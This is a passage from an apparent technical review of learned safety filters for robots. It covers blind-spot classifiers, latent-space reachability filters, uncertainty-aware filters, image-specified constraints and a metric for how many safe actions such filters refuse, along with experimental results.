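The feedback is hard to interpret. If a person corrects the agent even once, the observation is a blind spot. But a hundred approvals don't prove that the observation is safe, because all hundred vehicles may have been ordinary cars. Demonstrations are more ambiguous, since a person who acts differently from the agent may have chosen another acceptable action. The method therefore estimates how reliable each kind of label is and how common blind spots are. It then trains a classifier to extend the labels to observations without feedback. The classifier works only if blind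 spots are associated with something the agent does observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

The researchers tested the method on two simple computer games with a simulated person. In the version of Flappy Bird that represented the real world, some pipes were copper and required the bird to fly low, but the agent couldn't see what a pipe was made of. The average reward was −316 for an agent that never asked for help and 12.7 for one that always asked. With a classifier trained on corrections, the agent asked 14% of the time and averaged −125. With one trained on demonstrations, it asked 23% of the time and averaged −186.

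A third classifier learned from demonstrations after the simulated person had reviewed each disagreement and approved the harmless ones. Its labels were more accurate, but the agent asked for help only 5% of the time and earned −373, less than it would have earned without help. In the demonstrations, the person always flew low at the start, so the data contained no examples of flying high, which was where the agent got into trouble.

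Corrections have a similar gap, because the person steers the agent away before it reaches the most dangerous states. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reduced this problem by predicting where the agent would have gone and labelling those states too. The agent followed a fixed policy from simulation throughout, so the method protects a finished policy. It also requires someone to be available to answer queries.

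### Latent safety filters

For some tasks, nobody can write down a suitable list of variables in the first place. When a robot picks up an open bag of sweets, its camera can't see where each sweet is, and engineers have no practical equations for how the bag will deform. But a person can tell from an image whether sweets have spilled. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use such judgements to build a latent safety filter:

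1. Record images and actions from a robot, including failures, and train a world model on them.
2. Label the recorded images as safe or unsafe. Train a classifier that gives the latent of a safe image a positive score and that of an unsafe one a negative score.
3. Use the world model in place of the robot to train a safety value and a backup policy by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with the classifier's score as the distance from harm.
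4. At run time, predict the latent that would follow the proposed action. If its safety value is above a threshold, carry out the action. Otherwise, use the backup policy.

In theory the threshold can be zero, but engineers often set it higher to allow for delay and numerical errors.

The third step makes dangerous states detectable before any harm is visible. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not to topple them. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the final image, at step 28, when the blocks had already fallen. The safety value was negative by step 14, when the blocks had begun to tip.

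The researchers then ran a trained policy from 50 starting positions. It toppled a block in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it. It completed the task in all the other runs. With so few runs, some of this difference may be chance. With a safety critic similar to that of Srinivasan and colleagues, built on the same world model, the policy failed in 28% of runs. At a stricter threshold, it failed in 22% but left the task unfinished in 70%.

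The bag test used a physical robot arm. The team recorded 1,300 movement sequences, including 1,000 with random actions and 150 demonstrations in which sweets spilled. To get a policy that often spilled, they trained one on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills lost one sweet each, and the fourth lost 24% of the contents. Without the filter, the policy frequently lost about 85%.

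The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but four failures in 15 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 8% to 55%. A better policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs, both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also stopped a human operator from jerking the bag up by its closed end, but allowed the operator to lift it by the open end.

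Nakamura and colleagues then replayed a recorded unsafe movement with unfamiliar bags. The filter prevented spills when they changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth, but not when they used another brand of sweets in stiffer bags. They suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the originals, while the world model had learned only how the original bags move.

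Like the learned critics described earlier, the filter needs examples of failure. A robot can spill sweets 150 times without lasting damage, but collecting examples this way would be unacceptable for failures that injure people. The filter also has no formal safety guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the safety value may all contain errors.

### When the images lack the relevant information

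*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested latent filters on two tasks where a colour camera does not show everything that matters. In the first, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. It did so in all 20 trials with both a thermal camera and the colour camera, but failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

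To measure how much an image reveals about safety, the researchers calculated

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the safety label Y before seeing the image X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio was about 0.22 for the colour images and 0.80 for the thermal ones. Ordinary accuracy hides much of this difference, because a simple classifier was correct for 87% of the colour images and 97% of the thermal ones. If safe and unsafe images count equally, its accuracy on the colour images falls to 63%.

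Thermal images can help during training even if the working robot has no thermal camera. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received only colour images but had to predict the thermal images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it often intervened earlier than necessary, and at widely varying temperatures, because it still couldn't measure the heat. The filter trained without thermal images also tended to intervene early, but its backup policy usually left the pan on the hotplate. The additional training therefore improved the choice of response more than its timing.

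In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour image clearly shows a spill after it has happened, but does not show beforehand whether the bottle is full. The researchers took a policy trained to spill and ran it 50 times with a full bottle. A world model that used only a camera gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused spills. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

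The team then used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that the filter would accept about 12% of the movements that cause spills. The table shows how often the filters let the robot pour in 50 new trials with each kind of bottle.

| Filter | Full bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch sensor | 14% | 60% |

Both filters were about equally safe with a full bottle, but the filter without touch input blocked 82% of harmless pours with an empty bottle. Calibration can make up for missing information only by blocking more actions. In both tasks, Kim and colleagues protected a fixed command or a finished policy, not a policy that was still learning.

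### Unfamiliar situations and wrong predictions

A world model can also make confident predictions about situations it has never encountered. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car approaching a forbidden region that was missing from the training data. When the car enters the region, the world model predicts that it will suddenly jump to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction does not detect the danger.

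Their filter treats unfamiliarity as a hazard. It uses several networks, trained separately to predict the next latent as a probability distribution, and calculates

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H measures uncertainty. If an outcome is random but familiar, all the networks predict a similarly wide distribution and u stays small. If the situation is new, their predictions tend to differ, which makes u large. The filter then replaces the classifier's score l(z) with

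min{ l(z), κ(c − u) }

where c is the largest permitted disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. The score becomes negative if the latent looks unsafe or the disagreement is too large, so the backup policy learns to avoid both. The researchers use conformal prediction to choose c from familiar recordings. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for a new one, but gives no guarantee that it will recognise a new one.

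The filter was tested on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter with u | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| Latent filter with a simpler measure of uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

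The simpler measure, which doesn't separate unfamiliarity from ordinary randomness, led to slightly fewer failures but left far more runs unfinished. This supports the more complicated calculation, though the filter using it still failed in a fifth of the runs.

Seo and colleagues then used a physical arm to play Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower and places it on top. The training data consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. In one test, the filter corrected a human operator's risky movements. In another, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over, and the filter prevented more collapses than the ordinary latent filter did. The commands in both tests came from outside the filter, and no policy was learning on the arm.

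The networks can agree on a wrong prediction if they have all learned the same mistake. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that such errors can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) proposes estimating the model's error during operation by comparing its predictions with new observations, then adjusting the safety value to allow for that error. The method resembles the updates by Shih and colleagues but does not require equations with an unknown parameter to estimate. It learns about errors from observations, so a sudden error just before a collision might leave too little time for a correction.

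### Constraints given as images

The latent filters described so far avoid failures that engineers defined before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user define the failure later with an image. For example, if a robot is sweeping sweets across a table, the user can show it an image of the sweets in a place where they must not go.

The filter compares the current latent z with the latent of the user's image, z_c, and gives the score

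l(z; z_c) = −sim(p(z), p(z_c))

where sim is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A lower score means that the scenes are more alike. The network p extracts the features that matter for the comparison. Without it, two images might count as similar because the robot arm is in the same position, even if the sweets are not. During training, the researchers use randomly chosen images from the world model's data as constraints, so that one safety value covers many possible requests. They set the similarity threshold by conformal prediction. A stricter setting makes the robot keep the sweets further from the forbidden place.

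In a simulated driving task with 50 different constraint images, the flexible filter's backup policy kept the car safe for 92.4% of the starting states from which safety was possible. A filter trained for a single fixed region achieved 90.8%. Removing the network p lowered the flexible filter's figure to 83.6%.

The researchers then tested the filter on a physical arm controlled by a human operator, and replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards forbidden places. The filter succeeded more often than a set of three filters trained for fixed regions. When the forbidden place lay between two of those regions, none of the three detected the danger. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the constraint image comes from the world model's training data, so a user could not rely on the method to protect a vase that never appeared in that data. Training p also required labels for the positions of the sweets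 in 300 recordings.

### How many safe actions a latent makes the filter refuse

A latent can omit information that the camera captured. World models are trained to predict the next latent, and their predictions may be accurate even if the encoder leaves out an obstacle. If a safe state and a dangerous one then have the same latent, a filter that receives only the latent can't distinguish them. It will either wrongly accept an action in the dangerous state or wrongly refuse it in the safe one.

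In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) introduce a measure of this problem that needs only recorded actions with safety labels. They group similar latents and similar actions into cells, because two recordings rarely have exactly the same latent. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe action.

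For example, suppose that 100 safe and 21 unsafe actions fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

The overlap is 60%, because 60 of the 100 safe actions are in cells B and C, which also contain unsafe actions. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both cells to avoid accepting any unsafe action, so it also refuses those 60 safe ones. It can accept cell A, which contains no unsafe actions. The overlap is therefore the lowest possible rate of false refusals for such a filter, if it may accept no unsafe action in the data. The measure is strict, since a single unsafe action in cell B is enough for all 50 safe actions there to count towards the overlap.

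The researchers used the overlap to compare three existing designs. One trains a classifier on the latent that the planner uses. Another adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate safety encoder on the labels alone.

The comparison took place in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. The ball's position and speed were known, but a block in its way appeared only in the camera images. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

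To measure the overlap, the team divided each latent space into 100 groups and the actions into nine. Each filter they ran used a trained classifier rather than these groups, with a threshold set by conformal prediction to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The last three rows of the table come from runs with the planner.

| | Planner's latent | Labels in world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
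|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Accepted when the block was the danger | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions, with almost the same overall rate of false acceptances. The third row shows that the overall rate can mislead. A filter on the planner's latent met the 2% target because it recognised most dangers from the walls, but it accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block.

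To check whether the latents contained information about the block, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. Adding the labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs judged correctly to only 10%, while the separate encoder reached 86%.

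The planner reached 72% of its goals both with the separate encoder and without any filter, but the separate encoder reduced wall contacts from 37% of episodes to 6% and block contacts from 11% to 1%. The other two filters led to even fewer wall contacts, but largely by stopping the ball. They left it stuck in 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 22% for the separate encoder.

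The overlap depends on how finely the researchers divide the latent. With 200 groups instead of 100, it fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37% for the three designs, so it is more useful for comparing latents divided into the same number of groups than for judging a single latent. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a group, which is why the filter on the planner's latent refused far fewer than 96% of safe actions.

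Lost information may not explain the whole difference between the designs. The same kind of classifier, given the true positions of the ball and the block, refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% when it used the separate encoder. That encoder may have put the information in a form the classifier could use more easily. The choice of design mattered less when the filters could accept more unsafe actions. When they could accept 20% of unsafe actions, all three designs refused about 4% of safe ones.

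These results come from one maze and one world model, and the 2% guarantee applies to the random actions in the data, not to those a planner chooses. A separate encoder can recover information the world model discards, but it is still limited to what the camera captured. It would have recognised the block, but it could not have measured the temperature of Kim and colleagues' wax from colour images that don't reveal it.

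### Learning on the physical robot

None of these robot-arm experiments used a filter to protect a policy while it learned on the arm. Wendl and colleagues' race car did learn on physical hardware, under a limit on its average cost.

Learning is more demanding than the tests with finished policies, partly because it takes so many attempts. If the filter for the bag of sweets kept failing in 4 of 15 runs, a robot that practised 1,000 times would spill sweets about 267 times, and someone would have to refill the bag after each large spill. A trial of shielded learning should therefore record the hours of practice, how often the filter intervened, any damage, and how often a person had to reset the scene, as well as the number of failures per attempt.

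The calibration problem from the previous section also applies here, because the policy keeps changing. Seo and colleagues' filter would block actions that are too unfamiliar. That makes sense for a finished policy, but a robot that is still learning needs to try some of those actions to improve its world model. Seo and colleagues suggest that future work could reward a robot for exploring where its networks disagree, which is the opposite of what their filter does. To combine the two, engineers would have to decide how much disagreement to allow before the robot has tried the action.
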